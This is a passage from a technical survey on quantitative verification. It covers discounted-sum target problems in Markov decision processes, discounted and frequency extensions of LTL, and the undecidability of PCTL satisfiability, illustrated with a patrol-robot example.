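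To compute the probability of a given target, the algorithm needs only the sequences with finitely many suffix sums, which a finite automaton can recognise. Let λ = p/q and t = a/b in lowest terms. Every suffix sum in such a sequence is a multiple of 1/(bp), because any other denominator would lead to infinitely many values. For λ = 2/3, t = 1 and the digits 0 and 1, the possible states are the seven multiples of 1/2 from 0 to 3. From the starting state 1, the digit 1 leads to state 0, and the automaton then accepts if only zeros follow. The digit 0 leads to 3/2, from which both digits lead to quarters, which the automaton rejects. In general, the automaton has on the order of bq²μ states, where μ is the largest absolute value of the integers. Combining it with the Markov chain gives the exact probability, which is always rational, in pseudo-polynomial time.

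The result also makes it possible to approximate the probability that the sum *exceeds* a threshold. Earlier methods followed paths for n steps and set aside those that could still end on either side of the threshold. As n grows, the share of these undecided paths shrinks towards the probability of hitting the threshold exactly. That probability may be positive, so the share may never fall below a chosen ε and the algorithm may never stop. Subtracting the exact-hit probability removes this obstacle. The method works for λ = 0.9 as well as for λ = 1/2, but no bound on its running time is known.

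### Finite and infinite memory

The original difficulty returns when an agent can choose actions. Suppose an MDP has a single state and two actions, with rewards 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is a discounted sum of exactly 3/2 with λ = 2/3. The rule from the search above, "choose 1 if the remaining target is at least 1", achieves this with probability 1. But the rule has to remember the remaining target, whose denominator doubles at every step, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

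Every finite-memory policy has probability 0 of hitting 3/2, even if it randomises. Such a policy turns the MDP into a finite Markov chain, where the theorem rules out sequences with infinitely many suffix sums, and every sequence that hits 3/2 is of this kind. A planner that searches only finite-memory policies would therefore report that the goal is impossible, although a short program with unlimited storage achieves it every time.

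For any rational λ, Bertrand and colleagues compute two related values, each with an optimal deterministic policy, in pseudo-polynomial time. The first is the highest probability of hitting the target that a *finite-memory* policy can achieve. The second is the lowest probability under any policy, which matters if the goal is to avoid the exact value. The computed policies use memory on the order of bq²μ. If an optimal policy for hitting the target exists, either this much memory is enough or every optimal policy needs infinite memory.

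The approach extends to games in which an opponent tries to prevent the hit. If the agent must use finite memory and the opponent may use any strategy, the agent's best guaranteed probability of a hit is computable. Without random moves, solving the game takes pseudo-polynomial time, which settles the finite-memory version of a problem that Paul Hunter and Raskin left open in 2014.

### The queries that remain open

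Computing the highest probability of hitting a target over *all* policies is still an open problem for general rational λ. In the MDP with one state, this probability is 1 if the target problem has a solution and 0 otherwise, so an algorithm for MDPs would also solve the target problem.

The same obstacle affects planning tasks that do not mention exact targets. A percentile query asks for one policy that meets several probability thresholds, such as "with probability at least 0.9 the discounted energy use is at most 10, and with probability at least 0.5 the discounted reward is at least 4". If every action has a second reward that is the negative of the first, a query can require a discounted sum of at least t in the first reward and at least −t in the second, both with probability 1. Together, these inequalities force the first sum to equal t. Percentile queries with discounted sums are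 therefore at least as hard as the target problem, and so is multi-objective model checking, where a policy must satisfy several discounted objectives at once.

Mickael Randour, Raskin and Ocan Sankur avoid the problem by allowing a tolerance ε. Their algorithm for percentile queries may leave an instance unresolved if it is too close to the thresholds. The algorithm can ignore rewards after the step at which all later rewards together can change the sum by at most ε. For an energy budget or a delivery bonus, a small enough tolerance rarely matters. It matters more if a sum just below the threshold counts as a failure, because the unresolved instances are then those where the best policy only just meets the requirement.

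Some questions are open even for Markov chains, which involve no choices. Bertrand and colleagues can approximate the probability that a discounted sum exceeds a threshold, but they leave open whether this probability is always rational and, if it is, whether an algorithm can compute it exactly. For λ = 1/n, the answer to both questions is yes, because a comparator automaton reduces the threshold condition to a Büchi condition on a finite Markov chain.

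## Discounting, averaging and counting inside the formula

Weighted automata put numbers on transitions. Quantitative extensions of LTL put them in the formula instead, so that it can express requirements such as "reach the dock, the sooner the better" or "charge at least as often as you visit room A". Some of these extensions leave the complexity of LTL unchanged, while others make satisfiability undecidable. Combining two extensions can also make satisfiability undecidable, even if it is decidable for each one alone.

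### An "eventually" that loses value with time

In the logic of Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, a formula has a value between 0 and 1 on each word instead of being true or false. The logic keeps the ordinary X and U and adds a discounted "until", U_η, for every discounting function η that the user wants. Such a function gives a weight between 0 and 1 to each delay 0, 1, 2, …, decreases strictly and tends to 0. Examples are 0.9ⁱ and 1/(i + 1). The value of a formula at position i of a word follows these rules:

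- a proposition has value 1 if it is true at i, and 0 otherwise;
- ¬φ has value 1 minus the value of φ;
- φ ∨ ψ has the larger of the two values, and φ ∧ ψ the smaller;
- X φ has the value of φ at i + 1;
- φ U ψ has the value supₖ min( ψ at i + k, the lowest value of φ at i, …, i + k − 1 );
- φ U_η ψ has the value supₖ min( η(k) · (ψ at i + k), the lowest η(j) · (φ at i + j) over all j < k ).

The last two rules take the best result over all delays k ≥ 0. The discounted rule also shrinks each value according to how far ahead it lies. As in plain LTL, F_η φ stands for true U_η φ and G_η φ for ¬F_η ¬φ. If the robot first reaches the dock after n steps, F_η dock is worth η(n). If it first enters C after n steps, G_η ¬c is worth 1 − η(n), so a late failure lowers the value less than an early one. The value of a system is the greatest lower bound of the values of its runs.

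A formula can mix discounted and undiscounted operators. G F dock sets no deadline, but the value of G F_η dock depends on the longest wait. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, a robot that is never more than six steps from its next visit to the dock scores at least 0.53, and one that sometimes needs twenty steps scores at most about 0.12.

### Why a threshold cuts off the future

The threshold problem is to decide whether a system's value is at least some number v. For F_η dock with η(i) = 0.9ⁱ and v = 0.5, a run meets the threshold exactly when it reaches the dock within six steps, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53 and 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. An ordinary automaton can therefore check this condition with seven waiting states, one for each delay from 0 to 6.

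For larger formulas, Almagor and colleagues build an automaton whose states are assertions such as "φ > t" or "φ < t". When the automaton reads a letter, it breaks an assertion into simpler ones. "φ ∨ ψ > t" splits into "φ > t" or "ψ > t", and "¬φ > t" becomes "φ < 1 − t". A discounted "eventually" is either satisfied now, in which case the formula inside it must meet a higher threshold, or is postponed to the next step, where its weight is smaller. When the weight falls to t or below, the assertion is false and the branch ends.

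Suppose the robot should reach A and then hand over a parcel, with a discount of 0.9 per step for the trip and 0.8 per step for the handover. The formula is F₀.₉(a ∧ F₀.₈ parcel), and the overall threshold is 0.5.

| A reached at step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold left for the handover | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Further steps allowed | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

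From step 7 on, even an immediate handover is too late. The formula has infinitely many possible values, but the automaton is finite because only finitely many combinations of weight and threshold can occur before the branches end.

Thresholds of exactly 0 need separate treatment because no positive weight falls below 0. For "φ > 0", the algorithm replaces discounted operators with ordinary ones and continues as in LTL. This replacement is inexact on some words. If the waits between visits to the dock last 1, 2, 3, … steps, the word satisfies G F dock, but the value of G F_η dock is 0. The algorithm still answers the threshold question correctly, because the replacement is exact on eventually periodic words, and an automaton that accepts at least one word accepts an eventually periodic one.

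The discount factor 0.9 causes no difficulty here, although inclusion for discounted sums with this factor is an open problem. A discounted sum adds contributions from infinitely many steps, so a tiny remainder can decide whether the sum equals its target. A formula in this logic instead takes its value from a best or worst event and never adds two events.

### What discounting costs

With exponential discounting functions λⁱ, where λ is rational, threshold model checking is PSPACE-complete, as is model checking for plain LTL. The number of relevant steps is about log v / log λ. For a threshold of v = 0.5, this is 6 steps with λ = 0.9, 68 with λ = 0.99 and 692 with λ = 0.999. Almagor and colleagues describe the number as polynomial in the length of v and λ, but when λ is near 1, each additional 9 multiplies it by about ten. The PSPACE bound still holds because a counter that runs to 692 fits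 in ten bits. Other discounting functions may need more memory, depending on how slowly they approach 0.

The same automaton decides whether any word has a value above v, or below it. For synthesis, it gives only a partial answer. If the algorithm finds a controller, that controller guarantees a value of at least v, but possibly no more. If it finds none, no controller guarantees more than v. The logic remains decidable with several additions, including operators for the past, discounting towards a value other than 0, and multiplication of a subformula by a constant. Multiplication lets a formula give, for example, full value to an immediate response and two thirds to a response one step later.

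Strategy logic extends LTL to several agents. Its formulas can state that an agent has a strategy that works whatever the others do, or that a set of strategies is a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (Mittelmann, Murano and Perrussel, 2023) adds discounted operators to this logic. In one of its examples, two voters, Ann and Bob, see candidates a, b and c in turn and hire the first one they both accept. Bob values any hire after i steps at (1/2)ⁱ. Ann values b at 1 whenever b is hired, and anyone else at 1/(i + 1). If Ann rejects a and Bob accepts everyone, they hire b after two steps, which is worth 1 to Ann and 0.25 to Bob. This is an equilibrium because Ann already has the maximum value and Bob cannot do better alone, since Ann would still reject a.

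Discounting does not increase the worst-case complexity here either. If strategies may depend only on the current position, model checking is PSPACE-complete. If they may depend on the whole history, the complexity grows with the number k of alternations between "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy". For exponential discounting, Mittelmann and colleagues obtain a bound of (k + 1)-EXPTIME, meaning running time up to a tower of k + 1 exponentials, which is the same bound as for strategy logic without discounting.

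### Adding an average of two values

An owner may want to trade one goal against another, such as reaching A soon and staying out of C for long. Conjunction takes the lower of two values, so improving the higher one has no effect. The averaging operator ⊕ gives φ ⊕ ψ half the sum of the two values, so F_η a ⊕ G_η ¬c weights the two goals equally. Adding ⊕ to LTL without discounting keeps model checking in PSPACE. Almagor and colleagues prove that model checking is undecidable when a logic has both ⊕ and any discounting function.

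The reason is that the two features together can compare the lengths of two blocks. Take a word that consists of i letters a, then j letters b, then only #. Two formulas measure the blocks:

- CountA = a U_η ¬a has value η(i);
- CountB = a U (¬a ∧ (b U_η ¬b)) has value η(j).

The published CountB leaves out "¬a ∧". Without it, the inner formula already has its highest value at the first a, because b is false there, and the length of the second block has no effect. With the correction, the comparison is

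(CountA ⊕ ¬CountB) ∧ (¬CountA ⊕ CountB),

and its value is 1/2 − |η(i) − η(j)|/2. A discounting function never takes the same value twice, so the result is 1/2 if i = j and less than 1/2 otherwise. With η(i) = 0.9ⁱ, blocks of length 3 and 4 give about 0.464, and blocks of length 30 and 31 give about 0.498. For lengths 300 and 301, the value is within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1/2 but still below it. A word can store the counters of a two-counter machine as blocks of this kind, and the formula can then check that each step changes them correctly.

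The automaton construction fails at the step that splits an assertion into assertions about its parts. Splitting "φ ∨ ψ > t" requires only the threshold t for each part. But "φ ⊕ ψ > 1/2" requires the values of φ and ψ to add up to more than 1, and that total can be divided between them in infinitely many ways, so no finite set of thresholds covers every case.

The undecidability depends on asking for an exact answer. Nakagawa and Hasuo's *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting* (2014) gives an algorithm that takes a margin ε and finds a path of a given system whose value is within ε of the best possible. It works with ⊕ and with any other operator that is continuous and never decreases when its inputs increase. Once a discount is small compared with ε, the algorithm can ignore later events, so it doesn't need to distinguish two blocks of lengths 300 and 301 from two blocks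 of equal length. Their prototype still needed substantially more computation to handle averaging.

Even a search for a best path needs a margin, because a best path may not exist. The formula F dock ∧ G_η ¬dock requires the robot to reach the dock eventually, but its value is higher the later the robot arrives. Arriving after n steps gives the value 1 − η(n), which approaches 1 as n grows. Never arriving gives 0, so no path attains the value 1.

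Almagor and colleagues point out that the branching-time logic CTL, extended with the same combination of discounting and weighted averages, has a polynomial-time model-checking algorithm. In CTL, each subformula has one value per state of the system, so an average combines two numbers that the algorithm has already computed. In LTL, both operands refer to the same unbounded path, so an average can compare two parts of that path.

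### Discounted LTL for MDPs

Alur and colleagues use a closely related logic for planning under uncertainty, with two changes to its operators. Every temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1, and "next" has one too:

- X_λ φ at position i has the value λ · (φ at i + 1);
- φ U_λ ψ has the value supₖ min( λᵏ · (ψ at i + k), the lowest λʲ · (φ at i + j) over all j < k ).

Without undiscounted operators, a formula cannot express the requirement that the robot visit A infinitely often regardless of the delays. G_λ F_μ a instead gives higher values to runs with more visits at shorter intervals. λ controls the weight of later visits, and μ controls the weight of the length of each interval.

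The other difference is that a policy's value is the *expected* value of the formula, whereas Almagor and colleagues use its value on the worst run. In the corridor of the patrol building, "left" fails one time in ten. The worst run never reaches A, so the worst-case value of F₀.₉ a is 0. The expected value is 0.9·0.9 + 0.1·0.9·0.9² + … ≈ 0.89.

Expected values bring back the problem of infinite memory. Suppose the charger is occupied for a random number of steps. When it becomes free, the robot can charge for as long as it likes and then go to room B. The goal is

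F₀.₅ G₀.₉ charging ∧ F₀.₉ b,

which asks for a long charge that starts early, and for an early arrival at B. If the robot waits w steps and then charges for k steps, the value is the smaller of 0.5ʷ(1 − 0.9ᵏ) and 0.9ʷ⁺ᵏ. Charging longer raises the first number and lowers the second. The best k is 10 after a wait of one step, 28 after five and 55 after ten. During the wait, the first number shrinks much faster than the second, so the robot can postpone B for longer before the second becomes the lower of the two. To act optimally it must remember the exact length of a wait that has no upper limit.

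This happens because the factors differ. If all three are 0.9, waiting shrinks both numbers at the same rate, and the best charge lasts seven steps however long the wait was. Alur and colleagues prove that when a formula uses a single discount factor, a finite-memory optimal policy exists and an algorithm can compute one. Their proof turns the formula into a reward machine, a finite-state machine whose rewards have a discounted sum equal to the formula's value.

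In May 2023, Alur and colleagues listed computing an exactly optimal policy for formulas with several discount factors as an open problem. The 2026 algorithms for discounted sums do not solve it, because they concern the probability of hitting a target sum, whereas this problem concerns the expected value of nested maxima and minima. Near-optimal policies can be computed for any mixture of factors, because two words that agree for long enough have nearly the same value. A planner can therefore stop after about log ε / log λ steps, where ε is the allowed error and λ is the largest factor. For λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, that is 44 steps. The planner has to distinguish all sequences of labels up to that point, and their number can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The same cut-off also makes discounted goals learnable when the transition probabilities are unknown.

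### Counts, sums and frequencies in LTL

Unlike discounting, which measures how long something takes, other extensions measure how often it happens. They differ in what they count, which part of the run they count over, and whether a formula may compare one count with another.

| Addition to the logic | Example for the robot | Decision problems |
|---|---|---|
| Counting up to fixed bounds | at most five visits to A before the next charge | EXPSPACE-complete |
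| Sum of a variable so far | at every moment, at least as many visits to the charger as to A | model checking undecidable with LTL, decidable with a fragment of CTL |
| Long-run average of a variable | in the long run, at least as many visits to the charger as to A | model checking decidable with LTL |
| "Until" with a frequency | in A for at least half of the time until the shift ends | satisfiability undecidable |
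| Majority of past positions | at every moment, in A for at least half of the time so far | satisfiability and model checking undecidable |
| Average value of a subformula over time | the average, over all moments, of how soon the robot next charges | computing the value undecidable |

Bounded counting keeps satisfiability and model checking decidable but can increase their complexity. An automaton can check "at most five visits to A before the next charge" with one state for each number from 0 to 5 and one for failure. Two independent counts up to 5 need 36 combinations. Plain LTL can express such requirements, but only by spelling out every visit. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, introduced a logic that attaches the bound to "until" as a number. The bound 1000 takes four digits to write but about a thousand states to track, and this exponential gap raises both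 problems from PSPACE to EXPSPACE. They become undecidable if a formula may subtract one count from another.

### Comparing two unbounded counts

To keep the battery charged, the robot's owner may require that, at every moment, the robot has visited the charger at least as often as room A. If the variable v is +1 on each visit to the charger, −1 on each visit to A and 0 otherwise, the running sum of v must never fall below 0. No finite automaton can check this requirement.

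Even so, this single demand is easy to verify for a given controller, because shortest-path methods can find any route with a negative total. Verification becomes harder when a logic can combine such comparisons freely. Together, "at least as many visits to the charger as to A" and "at least as many visits to A as to the charger" mean that the two counts are equal. If each visit to the charger adds 1 to a counter and each visit to A subtracts 1, equality means that the counter is 0. With a second pair of rooms as a second counter, the robot's route can record a run of a two-counter machine.

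A formula of the form "always, if the record takes the zero branch, the two counts are equal" then checks every zero test in a single run, because "always" applies the comparison at every position. The weighted automata for plain sums needed a separate run for each test. The formula for the whole machine is satisfiable exactly when the machine halts. With a fixed bound on the counts, the same formula would describe a machine with finitely many configurations, and an algorithm could explore them all.

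Prefix-accumulation assertions express these comparisons directly. Sum(v) ≥ c holds if the total of a system variable v from the start of the run to the present is at least a fixed number c, and Avg(v) ≥ c holds if the average over the same period is at least c. Adding these assertions to LTL makes model checking undecidable. Model checking remains decidable when they are added to the fragment of CTL whose temporal operators are "in some next state", "in every next state", "on some path eventually" and "on every path always". The charger demand belongs to this fragment, since it requires Sum(v) ≥ 0 on every path at every moment.

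The fragment is weaker than LTL. "On some path eventually" can express that a path reaches a moment where the counts are equal, but it cannot impose conditions on the moments in between. The fragment therefore cannot check a machine's record, which requires one path that passes all the machine's tests. Even decidable problems in this setting can have high complexity. Almagor and colleagues note that the known algorithms for accumulated values depend doubly exponentially on the size of the *system*, whereas model checking for their discounted logic needs only nondeterministic logarithmic space in that size.

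### Frequencies and majorities

Many requirements allow occasional failures. In *Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic*, Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2012) give the example of a real-time system that must meet at least 95% of its deadlines. Their logic relaxes φ U ψ to φ U^≥r ψ, where r is a fraction between 0 and 1. The formula holds if ψ is true at some position j and φ is true at at least r·j of the j positions before it. Counting positions from 0, the formula a U^≥½ b is true on the word c b a a b b c c c … because there is a b at position 4 and two of the four positions before it are a. The b's at positions 1 and 5 do not meet the condition, since the share of a's before them is 0 and 2/5 respectively.

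Fractions seem less dangerous than exact counts, but two of them are enough to recover equality. Suppose the symbol "end" occurs once and the robot can never be at the charger and in A at the same time. The formula

(charger U^≥½ end) ∧ (a U^≥½ end)

requires each place to take up at least half of the time before the end. This is possible only if each takes up exactly half, so the robot spends equally many steps in both.

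Bollig and colleagues announced in 2012 that satisfiability is undecidable for frequency LTL, but decidable for a fragment that is still more expressive than LTL. Paul Gastin found a flaw in their undecidability proof. The result is correct, and Bollig, Decker and Leucker (2020) gave a new proof in *Erratum to "Frequency Linear-time Temporal Logic"*. The new proof writes each counter value as a block of symbols and requires matching symbols to occur equally often from various starting points to the end of the record. If two counts are equal from position p to the end, and also from a later position q to the end, they are equal between p and q. Working backwards, the proof can therefore check every step of the machine, although each formula only measures up to the end.

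A few months earlier, Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn (2020), in *"Most of" leads to undecidability*, proved a stronger result for finite words. They took LTL with "eventually" as its only temporal operator and added PM φ, which holds if φ was true in at least half of all past positions. Satisfiability and model checking are undecidable for this logic, and remain so if PM is replaced by an operator that only identifies the most frequent letter so far.

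Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn use counting to recover a form of "next", so a logic without that operator can describe the consecutive steps of a machine. They label every position either white or shadow, starting with white at position 0, and require a position to be white if and only if exactly half of its past was white. The formula PM white ∧ PM ¬white holds when exactly half of the past was white, which is possible only at even-numbered positions. Position 1 must therefore be a shadow. Position 2 has one white position among its two predecessors, so it must be white, and by the same argument the colours alternate forever. Further equal-count conditions copy information from each white position to the shadow right after it, which allows a formula to link neighbouring steps.

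Their proof depends on using the percentage operators under negation. Bednarczyk and Michaliszyn also define a logic that contains all of LTL but restricts where percentage operators may appear, and they prove that its satisfiability is decidable. An engineer who only needs a few lower limits on frequencies may be able to stay within such a restriction. But a requirement such as "whenever the robot has not been at the charger for half of the time, it must return" already puts the percentage under a negation.

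### Averages over the whole run

*Averaging in LTL* (Bouyer, Markey and Matteplackel, 2014) adds averaging over time to the logic as a temporal operator. One version takes the long-run average of a subformula's value over an infinite run, and another, a counterpart of "until", averages the values before an event. Unlike ⊕, which combines two values at the same moment, these operators combine the values of one formula at many moments. Computing a formula's value is undecidable, and so is approximating it. Accepting a margin of error made discounting with ⊕ decidable because events far in the future had almost no weight. An average over time gives a distant step as much weight as an early one, so there is no point after which an algorithm can ignore the rest of the run.

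Long-run averages are much easier to handle when a formula cannot use them to compare counts at particular moments. LTL remains decidable with path-accumulation assertions, which limit the long-run average of a system variable over the whole run. Such an assertion has one truth value per run, as in a mean-payoff problem, and an algorithm can look for cycles whose averages satisfy all the limits at once. *On Frequency LTL in Probabilistic Systems* (2015) similarly uses an operator that requires a formula to hold with a given long-run frequency, and that formula may itself contain temporal and frequency operators. For Markov chains, computing the probability that a run satisfies such a requirement has the same complexity as for plain LTL. The probabilistic setting makes this easier because almost every run of a finite Markov chain settles into fixed long-run frequencies.

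The robot's owner can therefore replace the charger demand with either of two decidable conditions, both of which can be combined with other LTL goals. The first requires the long-run average of v to be at least 0. This is weaker than the original demand, because the lead of visits to A can grow without bound as long as it grows more slowly than the number of steps. For example, if the lead after n steps is about √n, the average still tends to 0.

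The second substitute is stricter than the original and needs only a finite automaton. Each visit to the charger adds one credit, up to a maximum of ten, and each visit to A uses one. A robot that never visits A without a credit has never visited A more often than the charger, because the capped balance cannot exceed the uncapped one. The automaton has eleven states for the balance and one for failure, and works with the usual methods for model checking, synthesis and MDPs. It rejects a robot that charges twenty times and then visits A twenty times, which the original allows, but the owner may want this if the battery is full after ten charges.

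## Probability thresholds inside the formula: the logic PCTL

An LTL formula describes a single run, even when it includes discounts or counts. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes what may happen from a given state. Hansson and Jonsson introduced it in 1994 by taking CTL and replacing "on some path" and "on every path" with probability thresholds. The owner of the patrol robot can then write

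G=1 F≥0.9 charger,

which demands that from every reachable state, the chance of reaching the charger is at least 0.9. Testing a known system against such a formula takes polynomial time. Deciding whether *any* system satisfies it is highly undecidable, which makes it harder than the halting problem.

A PCTL formula is true or false at a state of a Markov chain, which may have infinitely many states. Propositions, "not" and "and" work as usual. The temporal operators each carry a threshold, given by a comparison such as ≥, < or = and a rational number r between 0 and 1:

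- X≥r φ holds at a state if the next state satisfies φ with probability at least r;
- φ U≥r ψ holds if a run from the state satisfies "φ until ψ" with probability at least r;
- φ Uᵏ≥r ψ is the same, except that ψ must come true within k steps.

F and G are abbreviations, as in LTL. G=1 φ means that φ holds at every reachable state. Each temporal operator in PCTL needs its own threshold, so a single threshold cannot cover a combination such as G F charger.

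### Checking a known robot

Suppose a fixed controller takes the robot from the corridor to the charger with probability 0.5, to A with probability 0.4 and to C, which has no exit, with probability 0.1. From A the robot goes to the charger or back to the corridor, with probability 0.5 each. Let x and y be the chances of reaching the charger from the corridor and from A. Then

x = 0.5 + 0.4y
y = 0.5 + 0.5x,

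so x = 0.875 and y = 0.9375. A model checker marks A and the charger as satisfying F≥0.9 charger, and leaves the corridor and C unmarked. It then treats the mark as an ordinary proposition and moves to the outer operator, here by looking for a reachable state without the mark. The corridor is one, so the robot fails.

Larger formulas are checked the same way, starting with the innermost subformulas. Each "until" without a step bound requires solving one system of linear equations, with one unknown for every state whose probability of reaching the target is strictly between 0 and 1. An "until" with a step bound of k requires k rounds of averaging instead. Bertrand, Fearnley and Schewe, in *Bounded Satisfiability for PCTL* (2012), contrast this polynomial-time task with the much harder task of finding a system that satisfies a formula.

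The number 0.9 in the owner's demand is misleading, because the demand can hold everywhere only if the robot reaches the charger with probability 1. If the charger can be reached from every state, then every strongly connected part in which a finite chain can settle contains it, so the robot gets there with probability 1. For example, if the robot returned to the corridor instead of getting stuck in C, the first equation would be x = 0.5 + 0.4y + 0.1x, and both chances would be 1. A threshold under "always" has an effect of its own only if the rule limits where it applies or how many steps it allows. The earlier demand about reaching B without entering C, for instance, applies only in the corridor.

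### Rules that may contradict each other

Suppose the owner adds a second rule, G≥0.05 ¬charger, meaning that with probability at least 0.05 the robot never uses the charger. No system satisfies both rules, even though 0.9 and 0.05 add up to less than 1. In any Markov chain, finite or infinite, the chance of reaching the charger tends to 0 along almost every run that never reaches it, but the first rule requires this chance to stay at 0.9 or more.

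Finding such contradictions automatically is the satisfiability problem. A formula is valid, meaning it holds in every system, exactly when its negation is unsatisfiable. For CTL, an algorithm can merge all states that satisfy the same subformulas. With k subformulas, at most 2ᵏ states remain, so every satisfiable formula has a model of at most exponential size. This small-model property puts CTL satisfiability in EXPTIME.

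Merging fails for PCTL because the truth of a formula at the next states may not determine its truth now. Suppose a state has two successors, each with probability 1/2, and only the first satisfies F≥0.2 charger. If the chances of reaching the charger from the successors are 0.3 and 0, the chance now is 0.15 and the formula is false, but if they are 0.5 and 0, the chance now is 0.25 and the formula is true. An algorithm would have to keep the exact probabilities, which have infinitely many possible values.

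### Formulas with only infinite models

Some satisfiable PCTL formulas have no finite model at all. Brázdil, Forejt and colleagues, in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL* (2008), give the example

G>0 (¬a ∧ F>0 a).

If a stands for the charger, this means that with positive probability the robot never charges, although at every moment it still might. In a finite chain, the positive probabilities of reaching the charger have a smallest value ε. While the robot is in states where charging is still possible, its probability of reaching the charger is always at least ε, so the probability that it stays in such states forever without charging is 0.

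An infinite chain can satisfy the formula by making the chances of charging shrink. If the robot goes to the charger with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/16 at the second, 1/64 at the third and so on, the probability that it never charges is about 0.69. Brázdil and colleagues also describe a model in which every random choice is a fair coin toss. The robot starts one place away from the charger and moves either one place closer or two places further away. Its chance x of ever arriving satisfies x = 1/2 + x³/2, which gives about 0.62, so the probability that it never arrives is about 0.38. Some other formulas do require vanishing probabilities, such as G=1 (X>0 a) ∧ G>0 ¬a, which requires every state to have a direct step to the charger.

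Researchers therefore also study *finite* satisfiability, which asks whether a formula has a finite model. For any fixed number n, an algorithm can decide whether a model with at most n states exists by treating the transition probabilities as unknown real numbers and solving the resulting polynomial constraints. Trying n = 1, 2, 3, … finds a finite model whenever there is one. If there is none, the search never ends, unless there is a computable limit on how large n needs to be. In *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable*, a talk about the result, Kučera (2026) says that such a limit is plausible at first sight, though perhaps one that grows like the Ackermann function.

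There is no such limit, because finite satisfiability is undecidable, as Miroslav Chodil and Antonín Kučera proved in 2024. *The Finite Satisfiability Problem for PCTL is Undecidable* (Chodil and Kučera, 2026) is the journal version. They had already announced in their April 2024 preprint, *The General and Finite Satisfiability Problems for PCTL are Undecidable*, that the problem over all models is highly undecidable. *The Satisfiability and Validity Problems for Probabilistic Computational Tree Logic* (Chodil and Kučera, 2025) contains the published proof of that stronger result and also covers validity.

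PCTL therefore has no sound and complete proof system. With such a system, a program could list all proofs and eventually confirm every valid formula. Validity would then be no harder than halting, which contradicts the 2025 theorem. There is also no sound and complete proof system for the formulas valid in all finite chains, because running one in parallel with a search for a finite counterexample would decide finite satisfiability, which is undecidable.

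### Storing a counter in two probabilities

The proofs encode a two-counter machine. A state of a Markov chain has only finitely many labels, so it cannot store an unbounded counter in them, but the probabilities of its next steps can take infinitely many values. In the version presented by Kučera (2024), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Probabilistic CTL*, a pair (v₁, v₂) represents a counter value, where v₁ is the chance that the next state satisfies a and v₂ the chance that it satisfies b. A fixed pair stands for 0, and adding 1 to the counter changes the pair to

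( (3/16)/(1 − v₁), (3/16)·v₂/(1 − v₁) ).

Starting from (1/2, 1/2), this gives:

| Counter | Chance of a next | Chance of b next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 3/10 | 9/160 |
| 3 | 15/56 | 27/1792 |

The chance of a falls towards 1/4 without ever reaching it, so every whole number has its own pair.

The formula must force the counter to change correctly from one state to the next. To subtract 1, it allows three kinds of next state: an a-state, where the computation continues, and a b-state or a c-state, where it stops. Let (u₁, u₂) be the pair at the a-state. The formula then sets the probabilities of two events within two steps to exactly 13/16:

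- the run stops at the first step, or takes two a-steps, so that (1 − v₁) + v₁u₁ = 13/16;
- the run stops in a c-state at the first step, or takes an a-step followed by an a-step or a b-step, so that (1 − v₁ − v₂) + v₁(u₁ + u₂) = 13/16.

If the counter is 1, the first equation is 5/8 + (3/8)u₁ = 13/16, so u₁ = 1/2. The second is then 7/16 + (3/8)(1/2 + u₂) = 13/16, so u₂ = 1/2, and the a-state has the pair for 0. The values 3/8 and 3/16 do not appear in the formula, and the same two conditions lead from the pair for n to the pair for n − 1 for every n ≥ 1. If the formula also fixes the starting pair as the one for n, its model needs at least n + 1 states. Changing only two numbers in the formula can therefore force the model to be arbitrarily large. Testing for 0 needs only the thresholds X=1/2 a and X=1/2 b, while adding 1 takes a longer set of conditions.

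The two conditions fix only averages, so states with the wrong pairs can satisfy them. Suppose the a-state should have the pair for 1, which is (0.375, 0.1875). Two equally likely a-states with pairs (0.35, 0.1875) and (0.4, 0.1875) would also satisfy the conditions, although neither pair represents a counter value.

Chodil and Kučera prevent this with a geometric argument. Plotted as points, the pairs for 0, 1, 2, … are corners of a convex region that lies above them, and a corner is never an average of other points in the region. In the example, (0.4, 0.1875) lies outside the region. The formula also requires that whenever a pair outside the region occurs, the pair obtained by subtracting 1 from it is an average of pairs that occur in the model. That pair would lie even further outside, and no average of the pairs in the model can equal it, so pairs outside the region cannot occur. The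 proof needs two probabilities per counter because with only one, the region would be an interval, whose only corners are its two endpoints.

The formula built in the 2024 proof always has a model, and it has a finite one exactly when the machine passes through finitely many configurations. The proof therefore does not settle whether satisfiability over all models is decidable. To address that question, Chodil and Kučera extended the geometric argument to infinite chains and encoded nondeterministic machines. Their new formula also requires that, from every state representing a configuration, the machine has a positive probability of reaching a chosen line again. This formula is satisfiable exactly when some computation returns to that line infinitely often, and determining whether such a computation exists is a standard highly undecidable problem.

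Simplifying the formulas or the models does not help much. Finite satisfiability is undecidable even for formulas of the form φ ∧ G=1 ψ in which φ and ψ use only "next" and "within two steps". Both problems remain undecidable if F and G are the only temporal operators. Kučera (2026), in *PCTL Satisfiability for Infinite Binary Trees*, proves that satisfiability is still highly undecidable when the model must be an infinite binary tree whose transitions all have probability 1/2.

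### A disputed answer from 2015

Whether PCTL satisfiability is decidable stayed open for about thirty years, and for part of that time the evidence suggested that it was. In 2008, Brázdil and colleagues proved that, for every fixed k ≥ 2, it is highly undecidable whether a formula has a model with at most k successors per state. They also showed that every satisfiable formula φ has a model with at most |φ| + 2 successors per state, where |φ| is the formula's length. Together, these results do not prove that satisfiability is undecidable, because the second bound grows with the formula while k is fixed. Brázdil and colleagues conjectured that satisfiability was decidable.

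In *On the Hardness of PCTL Satisfiability*, Chakraborty and Katoen (2015) then announced that satisfiability is highly undecidable. They translate an MDP into a formula whose models are supposed to be exactly the Markov chains that deterministic policies produce. Each state gets a unique label, and the formula requires the next-step probabilities at every state to match one of the available actions. The highly undecidable problem of finding a policy that meets a PCTL goal would then reduce to satisfiability.

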